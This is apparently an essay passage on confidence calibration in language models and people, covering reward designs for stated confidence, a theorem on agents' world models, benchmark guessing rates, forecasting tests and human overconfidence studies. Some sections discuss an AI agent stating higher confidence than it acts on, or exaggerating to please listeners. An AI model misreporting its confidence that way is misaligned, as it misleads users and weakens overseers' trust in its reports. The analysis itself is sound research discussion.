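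The improvement came mainly from the reward. Damani and colleagues prompted the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty, but this reduced its calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of just 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results were similar with other models and subjects. After training on mathematics, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with the Brier penalty and 0.26 without it. On new tasks, the error was 0.25 with the penalty and 0.49 without it. With OLMo-2 and the original questions, the penalty reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09. The reduction was smaller for Qwen3, from 0.36 to 0.23.

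### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of answering a question correctly after reading it, but it has more information after working through it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The method compares the first estimate with the model's success rate across its attempts at that question, and the second with whether the particular answer is correct. Each penalty is the squared difference, and correct answers earn a separate reward.

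They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared several rewards under the same conditions. These are the calibration errors of the confidence it stated after reasoning:

| Reward | Mathematics (trained) | Graduate-level science | Trivia | Hard factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correct answers only | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
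| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Confidence before and after reasoning | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Rewarding only correct answers again made calibration worse on the new tasks, while both calibration rewards improved it, so calibration learned on mathematics problems carries over to other subjects. It carries over least well to the questions the model most often gets wrong. The model was right on only about 5% of the hard factual questions, and even the best reward left it far too confident about them.

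On mathematics, a model of 30 billion parameters had an error of 0.03 with the Brier penalty and 0.02 with the new method. Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its results on the same mathematics questions, so this small difference may be partly luck. The results on the other subjects are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the versions.

To test whether it matters which target goes with which confidence, the researchers also swapped the targets. On mathematics, the smaller model was about equally well calibrated either way. But on all three new subjects, both models had larger errors with the swapped targets. This supports the idea that a reward should fit the information available when the model states its confidence.

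A low calibration error can be misleading, as one of the other methods shows. It asked for confidence only before reasoning, and the larger model then had an error of just 0.023 on mathematics. But if you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned to state nearly the same confidence for every question, as forecaster A does. With the method that asked both before and after reasoning, the right answer had the higher confidence about 80% of the time.

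### Training the answers instead of the report

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) think that training stated confidence calibrates only "a reporting interface". They found that a model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues stated different confidences when it gave the same answer several times. They prefer to measure confidence by how far repeated answers agree in meaning, and they train the answers themselves. An answer earns more if it is right and the model's other attempts agree with it, or if it is wrong and they don't. The model also gets a separate reward for being right.

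In practice, the reward for agreement depends on the absolute difference between agreement and correctness, so it isn't proper and can favour false certainty. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, its other attempts are all different wrong answers, and the two rewards have equal weight. The model earns 1.07 on average if it gives its best answer 60% of the time, and 1.2 if it always gives that answer. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

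Yu and colleagues trained models from three families on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. Averaged over all four, the calibration errors were:

| Reward | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Agreement among right answers | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yu and colleagues used stated confidence for the models trained with the Brier penalty and agreement between answers for the others, so it doesn't show that the Brier penalty leaves the answers themselves worse calibrated. They also tested an earlier method, Rewarding Doubt, which trains only stated confidence, using a version of the logarithmic score. With this method, Mistral's calibration error was also 0.13, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 55% on trivia and from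 42% to 19% on another set of general questions.

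## Whether greater capability brings calibration

Damani, Finlay and their colleagues made models better calibrated by rewarding calibration. A sufficiently capable agent might become calibrated without that reward, because it would do better at almost any task if its confidence matched how often it was right.

### A means to almost any end

A stock example in AI safety is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do better with true beliefs about metallurgy, where to find steel and what suppliers charge. Accurate beliefs would help with nearly any other goal too, so writers on AI safety call them instrumentally convergent. On this argument, moral beliefs are not instrumentally convergent, because believing that suffering is bad would mostly get in the way of making paperclips. Good epistemic norms would therefore come with capability, but developers would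 have to instil moral norms deliberately.

On this argument, simple systems need help with calibration. A weak language model may abandon a correct answer because the user hinted at a different one. But an agent capable of long and complicated projects would fail at them if it formed beliefs this way, even if it claimed not to care about the truth.

In a similar argument about toasters, Kornblith concludes that people have a reason to want accurate minds. The convergence argument instead predicts what capable agents will be like, so it also depends on a process, such as training or natural selection, that favours successful agents.

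Greater accuracy need not bring calibration. An agent can become much more accurate by getting better at discrimination while remaining as overconfident as forecaster C, whose certainty does no harm until a decision depends on the difference between 90% and 100%.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of the claim that competence requires accuracy. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that each state of the environment will follow when the agent takes a given action in a given state. They make these assumptions:

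- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and there are at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise.
- The agent is competent at goals with up to *n* steps, such as reaching a charger and then a door, including goals that it can achieve in more than one way. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

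They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, how anyone trained it or whether it is rational. They prove that an observer who sets the agent various goals and sees which actions it chooses can work out each probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose an agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, an observer can recover a probability of 50% to within about 7 percentage points. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 2 points.

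In the proof, an observer offers the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a robot pushing a door that sometimes sticks. The robot's first action commits it to pushing the door 100 times with one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. The observer repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 60. A perfectly competent robot always chooses the likelier goal, so if it switches from "more than" to "at most" when the number reaches 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot may never state this figure, but its choices must reflect it if they are always correct.

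This is a kind of calibration. If an observer can recover every probability to within 2 percentage points, events that the agent's choices treat as 70% likely happen between 68% and 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents that didn't meet the competence assumption. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent did as badly as possible at some goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

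The guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter most to people such as insurers and engineers. For the agent that can handle 101 steps, an observer can recover a probability of 1% only to within about 1.5 percentage points, so the observer can't tell an event that never happens from one that happens 2% of the time. The theorem also doesn't extend to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

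*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that randomise. A randomising agent has to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal the probabilities less precisely. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller range of goals is enough.

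### Facts that no goal depends on

The theorem doesn't show that capable agents will have calibrated credences about facts that are irrelevant to their goals. As Cifuentes describes the proof, each probability comes from goals that mention the event itself. To find out how often a door opens, for example, the observer has to set goals about how often it opens. If a robot is excellent at stacking boxes but hopeless at anything involving the door, the theorem doesn't limit how wrong the robot could be about the door. The result sounds comprehensive because the theorem assumes competence at goals of every kind, including some that depend on each probability.

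Real agents are competent at a narrower range of goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

The theorem is also about chance. The robot sees the whole state of its environment and is uncertain only about what will happen next. Kelly's uncertainty about whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed is different, because Russell's handedness was fixed long ago and Kelly just doesn't know it. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe. Cifuentes's extension covers hidden states, but if a hidden fact makes no difference to what an agent can achieve, success at its goals can't depend on its credence about that fact.

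Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that agents don't form each belief with a separate faculty. An agent that weighs evidence well when planning a delivery may use the same ability when someone asks about Russell. This is plausible, but how far good habits spread is an empirical question. In experiments by Finlay and colleagues, calibration training on mathematics improved calibration on other subjects too, but helped least with hard factual questions.

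### What an agent does and what it says

Suppose a programming agent says it is 99% sure that its code works, then spends an hour on further tests before installing it. Unless a failure would do serious damage, the extra testing makes sense only if the agent is acting on a lower confidence than it stated.

The convergence argument is much stronger for the confidence an agent acts on than for the confidence it states. An agent that misjudges the risk of a bug will test too much or too little, and its project will suffer. But what it says usually affects its goals only through the people who hear it. If they reward confidence, an agent with excellent judgement may do best by exaggerating, as The Weather Channel may have done with small chances of rain. Greater capability could then make stated confidence less reliable, because a more capable agent is better at working out what its listeners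 like to hear. If listeners keep records and stop trusting agents whose figures turn out wrong, honest figures serve the agent's goals better.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns an agent's choices, so an agent could satisfy it whatever it said about its confidence. They also warn that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses its world model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. But they describe a variant that may help to separate the confidence an agent acts on from the confidence it states. If one assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own picture of the world, the same method recovers that picture, whether or not it is accurate. An observer could then compare the picture with what the agent says.

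### The system that is always certain

Calibration error can fall as a system becomes more capable even if the system learns nothing about its own uncertainty. Suppose a system assigns 100% confidence to every answer. All its answers then belong to a single confidence group, so its calibration error, measured as the average gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers, is one minus its accuracy.

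If a system is always fully confident in its answers, its calibration error is 0.40 when it gets 60% of them right, 0.10 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. It looks better calibrated as its accuracy rises, but it remains equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

Something very close to this happened in Damani and colleagues' main experiment. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy and calibration error added up to 1 after rounding, both on the trained task (63.0% and 0.37) and on the new tasks (53.9% and 0.46).

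The improvement in accuracy still helps users. Someone who believes whatever the system says will be wrong far less often if it is right 99% of the time than if it is right 60% of the time. But she will have no warning of the remaining errors, which is a serious problem if a lot depends on one answer.

Researchers can separate calibration from accuracy by giving each system questions hard enough that it gets about half of them right. A system that always reports complete certainty then has a calibration error of about 0.50, however capable it is. Researchers can also check whether a system reports more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

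### Larger networks, better and worse

In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared older and newer image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In a small network of a 1990s design, confidence roughly matched accuracy. A much deeper modern network made fewer mistakes, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that making networks deeper or wider could improve accuracy while worsening calibration. They also found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which leaves the network's top answer unchanged.

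The results for language models looked more favourable to the convergence argument. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The models did this well for familiar kinds of question, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds.

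Nakkiran and colleagues later found no such improvement with size when base models answered open-ended questions. Calibration has therefore worsened, improved or stayed the same as systems grew, depending on how researchers trained them and measured confidence. These factors can easily hide any effect of capability itself.

### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that they say measures "knowledge calibration" as well as recall. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model can decline to answer. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports what it calls a hallucination rate. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and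 refusals. In effect, the rate is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

The rates for leading models differ greatly. They come from two Artificial Analysis articles: *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
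|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Some of these figures are inferred from the firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%. Fable 5.2's guessing rate is likewise inferred from its accuracy and its net score of 67. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on the firm's statement that only Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

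In this table, the models with more knowledge tend to guess more. This doesn't show that knowledge causes guessing, or that the Gemini models are the best calibrated. The test doesn't collect confidence ratings from the models, and a guessing rate depends on how confident a model has to be before it answers.

Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that faces 1,000 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 600 of them, a 60% chance on 200 and a 10% chance on the other 200. Its results depend on when it chooses to answer:

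| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 710 | 290 | 0 | 100% | 42 |
| when it is more than 50% confident | 690 | 110 | 200 | 35% | 58 |
| when it is more than 90% confident | 570 | 30 | 400 | 7% | 54 |

The model has the same knowledge and the same perfectly calibrated credences in every row, but its guessing rate ranges from 7% to 100%. A miscalibrated model could also match the last row, for example by being completely certain of the 600 answers it gives when only 570 are right. Part of the difference between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore be a difference in caution, which developers can change without teaching a model more facts.

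Other results suggest that guessing doesn't depend on capability in any simple way. The small model LFM3-1.7B guesses only 8% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis, and a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. On a revised set of questions, GPT-6 Astra guessed 50% of the time, and its more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed 59% of the time.

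The guessing rate has one advantage over calibration error. A system that claims certainty and answers every question has a rate of 100% however much it knows, so greater accuracy alone doesn't improve its rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate therefore can't be explained by accuracy alone. The model answers 58% of the questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly, so it must be fairly good at telling which answers it knows. This ability is called discrimination, and it shows in the model's behavior because the model chooses when to decline to answer.

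### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tests provide more direct evidence about calibration because models have to give probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models are given only the question, so they rely on what they learned in training.

The Brier score alone isn't enough to measure calibration in such tests, because it also depends on which events are being forecast. A forecaster who always says 10% about events that happen 10% of the time scores 0.09, while forecaster A, who is just as well calibrated, scores 0.25. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from several models, therefore reports calibration error alongside the Brier score.

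In early results, language models forecast less accurately than the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 scores on the ForecastBench benchmark, where the best model scored 0.136 by itself and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) examines calibration directly by comparing three models with the combined forecast of the Metaculus community on 568 questions. The models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, while the community scored 0.084 (lower is better). On the 414 questions the paper calls clean, the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, and the community scored 0.100. The weakest model therefore did barely better on these questions than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

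All three models also overestimated how likely events were to happen. When they gave probabilities of about 50%, those events usually happened less than half the time. Forecaster C, by contrast, gives probabilities that are too close to 0% and 100%.

The study appeared months before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show how well the newest models forecast. Of the three models it tested, Claude had the lowest Brier score and the lowest calibration error. This is what one would expect from the convergence argument, but comparing three models can't separate the effect of capability from differences in how their developers trained them.

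## How human believers differ

Comparing experts with novices is another way to test whether capability brings calibration, because experts know far more about their subjects. Researchers have measured people's calibration since 1906, when a government astronomer in Western Australia began attaching degrees of confidence to his weather predictions. How well calibrated people are varies too much from one setting to another to be summed up as general overconfidence.

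### Confidence in quizzes

Psychologists usually measure calibration with quiz questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Participants pick an answer and say how likely it is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed this research and found that people were overconfident in most tasks. British undergraduates, research institute staff and military personnel studying intelligence all gave similar results.

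People did even worse when they had to give ranges. Researchers asked them for a low and a high figure for some quantity, chosen so that the true figure had only a 2% chance of falling outside the range. In most studies, the true figure fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time. One researcher supplied years of past data with each of 14 questions, and 42% of the true figures still fell outside the ranges. On 11 of those questions, participants could have avoided every miss by giving the lowest and highest past figures.

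People's confidence reflected how much they knew. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, average confidence and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, so people were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect.

### Are the questions to blame?

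Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that the hard-easy effect comes largely from how psychologists measure confidence. The scale starts at 50%, so someone who gets half the answers right can't appear underconfident, and someone who gets all of them right can't appear overconfident. Any carelessness in using the scale will then look like overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

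Luck has a similar effect. Suppose someone is always 75% confident and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. She looks overconfident on a quiz where she happens to get 70% right and underconfident on one where she gets 80%. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems in studies of general knowledge, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

The choice of questions can also make people look overconfident. People often answer from clues that usually work, and a quiz may contain too many questions on which those clues mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, where the familiar association with Ireland suggests the wrong answer. Even someone who knows how often such clues work in general will look overconfident on a quiz full of these questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting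 (1991) developed a theory that predicts when overconfidence will appear, disappear or reverse. Juslin and colleagues found that specially selected questions gave different results from representative ones, even after allowing for difficulty.

Koriat (2018) found a related pattern in 16 experiments. Confidence rose with accuracy across questions that most people got right, but fell as accuracy rose across questions that most people got wrong. Confidence therefore seems to follow how many people give the same answer, and it is a guide to the truth only where most people are right.

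Research on professionals suggests that quiz design does not explain all overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed over 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although their work gives them strong incentives to be accurate.

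Friedman also asked some questions in two opposite versions. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), half of one group estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The officials tended to think that false statements were true. A misleading clue about the two organisations would raise one estimate and lower the other, so it can't explain a tendency to favour whichever statement the officials were shown.

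### Experts with and without feedback

Weather forecasting is the best-known exception to human overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues report rain forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the forecast chance of rain differed from its actual frequency by only three percentage points on average. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, likewise concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

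A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, and makes another forecast the next day. Racetrack bettors and expert bridge players also get clear results again and again, and Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) note in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that they too are well calibrated about their own predictions.

Expertise without such feedback seems to improve calibration much less. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, experienced clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 200 hospital patients was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident. Oskamp then taught some of the undergraduates four simple rules, which raised their accuracy from 67% to 73%, about the level of the best experts, while their confidence stayed at 78%. Their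 calibration improved only because they were right more often, just as the calibration of a system that is always certain improves when its accuracy rises.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether experts know the limits of their knowledge especially well. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated about psychology than about the other subjects.

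The feedback explanation has exceptions. One expert predicted attendance at two cinemas for 175 films or double bills and learned the result each time. The expert's ranges improved only in the first few days, and those meant to contain half of the results contained 37% of them. By contrast, 150 Israeli students with no experience of giving probabilities were very well calibrated when predicting what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and Russia.

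Professions also differ in their recruits and training, so comparing professions can't isolate the effect of feedback. A small 1958 experiment by Joe and Pauline Adams comes closer. Participants judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen of them saw their calibration results after each of five sessions, and their calibration error fell by an average of 48% between the first day and the last. Six others saw only a tally of their answers, without learning which were right, and their error rose by 36%.

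### What an hour of training changed

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a series of forecasting tournaments. Volunteers estimated, for example, the chance that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy by the end of the year. One team, the Good Judgment Project of Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others, randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in groups, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes in the first year. The team taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to beware of overconfidence.

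Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. On average the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought likeliest, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The results for each group were:

| Forecasters | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
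|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Rounding explains why some of the gaps don't match exactly. Training mainly reduced people's confidence, while teamwork mainly improved their accuracy.

Despite these averages, forecasters were overconfident at the top of the scale. They declared themselves certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

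In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the project for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. This is an impressive gain for such a short lesson, and it reflects overall accuracy, including discrimination.

The effect of scoring is harder to isolate. Every forecaster received Brier scores and could see a leaderboard, so the project had no unscored group for comparison. Tetlock's earlier survey of political experts had found persistent overconfidence, and Moore and colleagues note that those experts lacked timely feedback. But they also lacked training, practice and rewards for accuracy. Repeated scoring didn't bring steady improvement, since people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one. Forecasters who rated themselves as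 more expert on a question also weren't reliably better calibrated about it.

The project put the best 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while ordinary team members made 1.6. Their success reflects talent and effort as well as the scoring that everyone received.

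Calibration training doesn't always carry over to other tasks. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. But a brief warning may be enough for some people. In Friedman's study, officials became substantially less overconfident after two minutes of training that showed them data on how overconfident people tend to be.

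### Could miscalibration be useful?

If a few minutes of training can reduce overconfidence, it is puzzling that evolution and ordinary life haven't done so already. Some researchers answer that overconfidence has benefits.

In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argue that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, natural selection should favour a tendency to make the less harmful one. They call this error management. For example, people hear an approaching sound as closer than it is, which gives them more time to get out of the way.

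If one error would be worse than another, that can justify cautious behaviour without justifying a false belief. Suppose a walker sees something that has a 5% chance of being a snake. If a bite would be 100 times as bad as jumping back, she should jump whenever the chance is above 1%. She will jump if she thinks the chance is 60%, but she will also jump if she correctly thinks it is 5% and knows how bad a bite would be. Error management explains a miscalibrated credence only if she can't adjust her behaviour to the stakes in this way. An exaggerated alarm may well have been easier to evolve than a mind that weighs stakes and probabilities each time.

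Error management theory can also explain errors in either direction. Collins, in *The three faces of overconfidence*, quotes a review that calls the evidence that people overestimate themselves "thin and inconsistent". Smokers, for instance, greatly overestimate their risk of lung cancer. The theory can explain this as useful caution and overconfidence as useful boldness. To test it, researchers need to measure how harmful each mistake is before they know which way people err.

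Dominic Johnson and James Fowler make more definite predictions in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one does, it gets the prize. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the prize. Each individual claims the prize only if it believes it is stronger, and each can misjudge the other's strength.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a fight does 6 worth of harm to each side, and one of the two rivals correctly sees that they are about equally strong. If the other claims the prize half the time, she would gain 10 by claiming it when he backs down and lose at most 6 when he doesn't, for an average gain of at least 2. But she won't claim it, because she doesn't believe she is stronger. Someone who slightly overestimated her own strength would claim it and do better.

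Overconfidence therefore spreads when the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting and people are unsure how strong their rivals are. If the harm from a fight were 30, claiming would leave her at least 5 worse off on average even if she won every fight, so underconfidence would do better. If everyone could see exactly how strong everyone else was, overconfidence would only lead people into fights they were sure to lose.

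As with the snake, the benefit comes from acting boldly. An individual who knew the odds and the stakes could claim the prize at even odds without believing that she was stronger. The model shows how overconfidence could spread among creatures that follow a simpler rule, as people may do in some contests. It does little to explain overconfidence about absinthe. People also don't always overrate themselves against rivals. In the tournament's second year, forecasters were slightly overconfident in their forecasts, yet their mean rating of their own expertise was 2.44 on a five-point scale where 3 meant average.

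Overconfidence may also help people impress others. Moore and colleagues cite research in which the most confident members of a group had the most influence. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave participants a difficult test, then told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident in their private estimates too. In a separate comparison, participants whom the researchers had made more confident were more persuasive.

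This is better evidence that miscalibrated belief, and not just bold behaviour, can benefit the believer. But the benefit depends on listeners who can't check the believer's accuracy. In the forecasting tournament, people gained status through a leaderboard that ranked them by Brier score, and they were well calibrated. A wish to impress others can therefore favour calibration when accuracy is measured.

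### Differences from a language model

Many pressures shaped people, whereas a base model is trained only to predict text. Natural selection, which the philosopher Sharon Street uses in an argument about the nature of value, favours accuracy only where it helps in leaving descendants. Parents, schools and employers then reward many other things. This may be why human calibration is so uneven. In one study, the next day's high temperature should have fallen outside weather forecasters' ranges 25% of the time and did so 21% of the time. In another, forecasters were badly overconfident about temperature and rainfall over the next few days. Base models that answer immediately are well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. The contrast with people is smaller for finished assistants, which developers train on several objectives in turn.

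People also have many goals, which change over time, whereas a developer chooses a model's training objective and usually keeps it fixed throughout a stage of training. The tournament paid volunteers the same amount regardless of their accuracy, yet most of them spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Some may have been curious and others competitive, and any of them could lose interest the following year. If reasons to be calibrated depend on goals, a person can gain or lose those reasons, and nobody could tell from her pay.

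People can't believe things at will. A person who asks herself what to believe ends up asking what is true, so an order or a bribe can't directly change her confidence. Instructions to be well calibrated can even backfire. One team urged participants to make sure that their middle ranges captured half of the probability, and most of those who adjusted their ranges narrowed them, although the ranges were already too narrow. Training that works seems to give people evidence, such as a record of their past mistakes. A model doesn't choose its credences either, but developers can alter them much more directly, using a training procedure that changes the model's parameters without presenting any evidence that its confidence is too high.

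Evidence moves people even on matters they don't care about. Few quiz participants can have cared much about absinthe, but their confidence still rose and fell with their knowledge. They may have wanted to do well in the quiz, but that can't explain why someone who overhears how a film ends believes it even though she would rather not. By contrast, a system trained only to predict rain doesn't have to learn anything about wind unless that helps it predict rain. The difference is much smaller for language models, because their training text covers almost everything people write about. They also respond to evidence in a user's message on subjects nobody specifically rewarded them for.

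People express confidence in ways that serve their social ends. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because people resent getting wet without an umbrella more than carrying one for nothing. Decades later, Silver explained The Weather Channel's forecasts the same way. A forecaster has her own reputation to protect, whereas a model's confident tone may benefit its developer without serving any goal the model has. A base model isn't rewarded in training for pleasing an audience, although it may imitate writers who were trying to please theirs.

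Finally, a person can make calibration her own aim and train for it. The tournament's most dedicated forecasters built tools to compare each question with similar past events. Anyone can keep a record of her 70% guesses without somebody else rewarding her for it. By contrast, Damani and colleagues' model improved little when they only prompted it to analyse its uncertainty, and far more when they changed its reward. The officials who improved after two minutes don't seem to have needed a comparable change in incentives. This comparison is rough, since the studies used different tasks and measures, and a more capable model might make better use of such a prompt.

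### Where models resemble people

Weather forecasters and base models both become well calibrated when they make many predictions and each is checked against a clear outcome. Both can become less calibrated when an audience's approval, rather than accuracy, shapes their predictions, as may happen to models in preference training and to forecasters who fear complaints.

People and language models also make some similar errors. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, the assistants that reasoned step by step showed the hard-easy effect on mathematics problems. Part of Juslin and colleagues' explanation of this effect in people also applies to the assistants, because a model that gets nearly every answer right has little room to be overconfident.

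Koriat found that people tend to be more confident in answers that most others also give. Base models can similarly pick up popular misconceptions from their training text. In both cases, confidence can be a good guide to accuracy on most questions but a bad one on those where common opinion is wrong.

Calibration training also carries over imperfectly to new tasks in both people and models.

The models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* overestimated how likely events were, and Friedman's officials were too ready to accept the statements they were given. Models may have learned this tendency from human writing. But forecasting questions tend to be about dramatic events that usually don't happen, so the choice of questions may explain part of the models' error, as it does part of people's.

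## Whether dependence on training shows that the reasons are hypothetical

A language model's calibration depends heavily on what its developers rewarded, just as a forecaster's depends on the feedback she gets. This doesn't by itself show that the reason to be calibrated depends on a goal, because a reward that shaped a system isn't necessarily a goal the system has. People use the word "objective" for both, which can obscure the difference.

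### Three things called an objective

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge contrasts a system's training objective with what its users value. His example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training objective mainly measures how far the predicted atoms are from their real positions. Some biologists also want to know which forces fold a protein and how it folds so quickly, but the objective doesn't reward the program for helping with that.

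A system might also have goals of its own, meaning outcomes it steers towards in different circumstances. We can't tell what they are from its training objective. Similarly, natural selection favours people who leave descendants, but many people don't want children.

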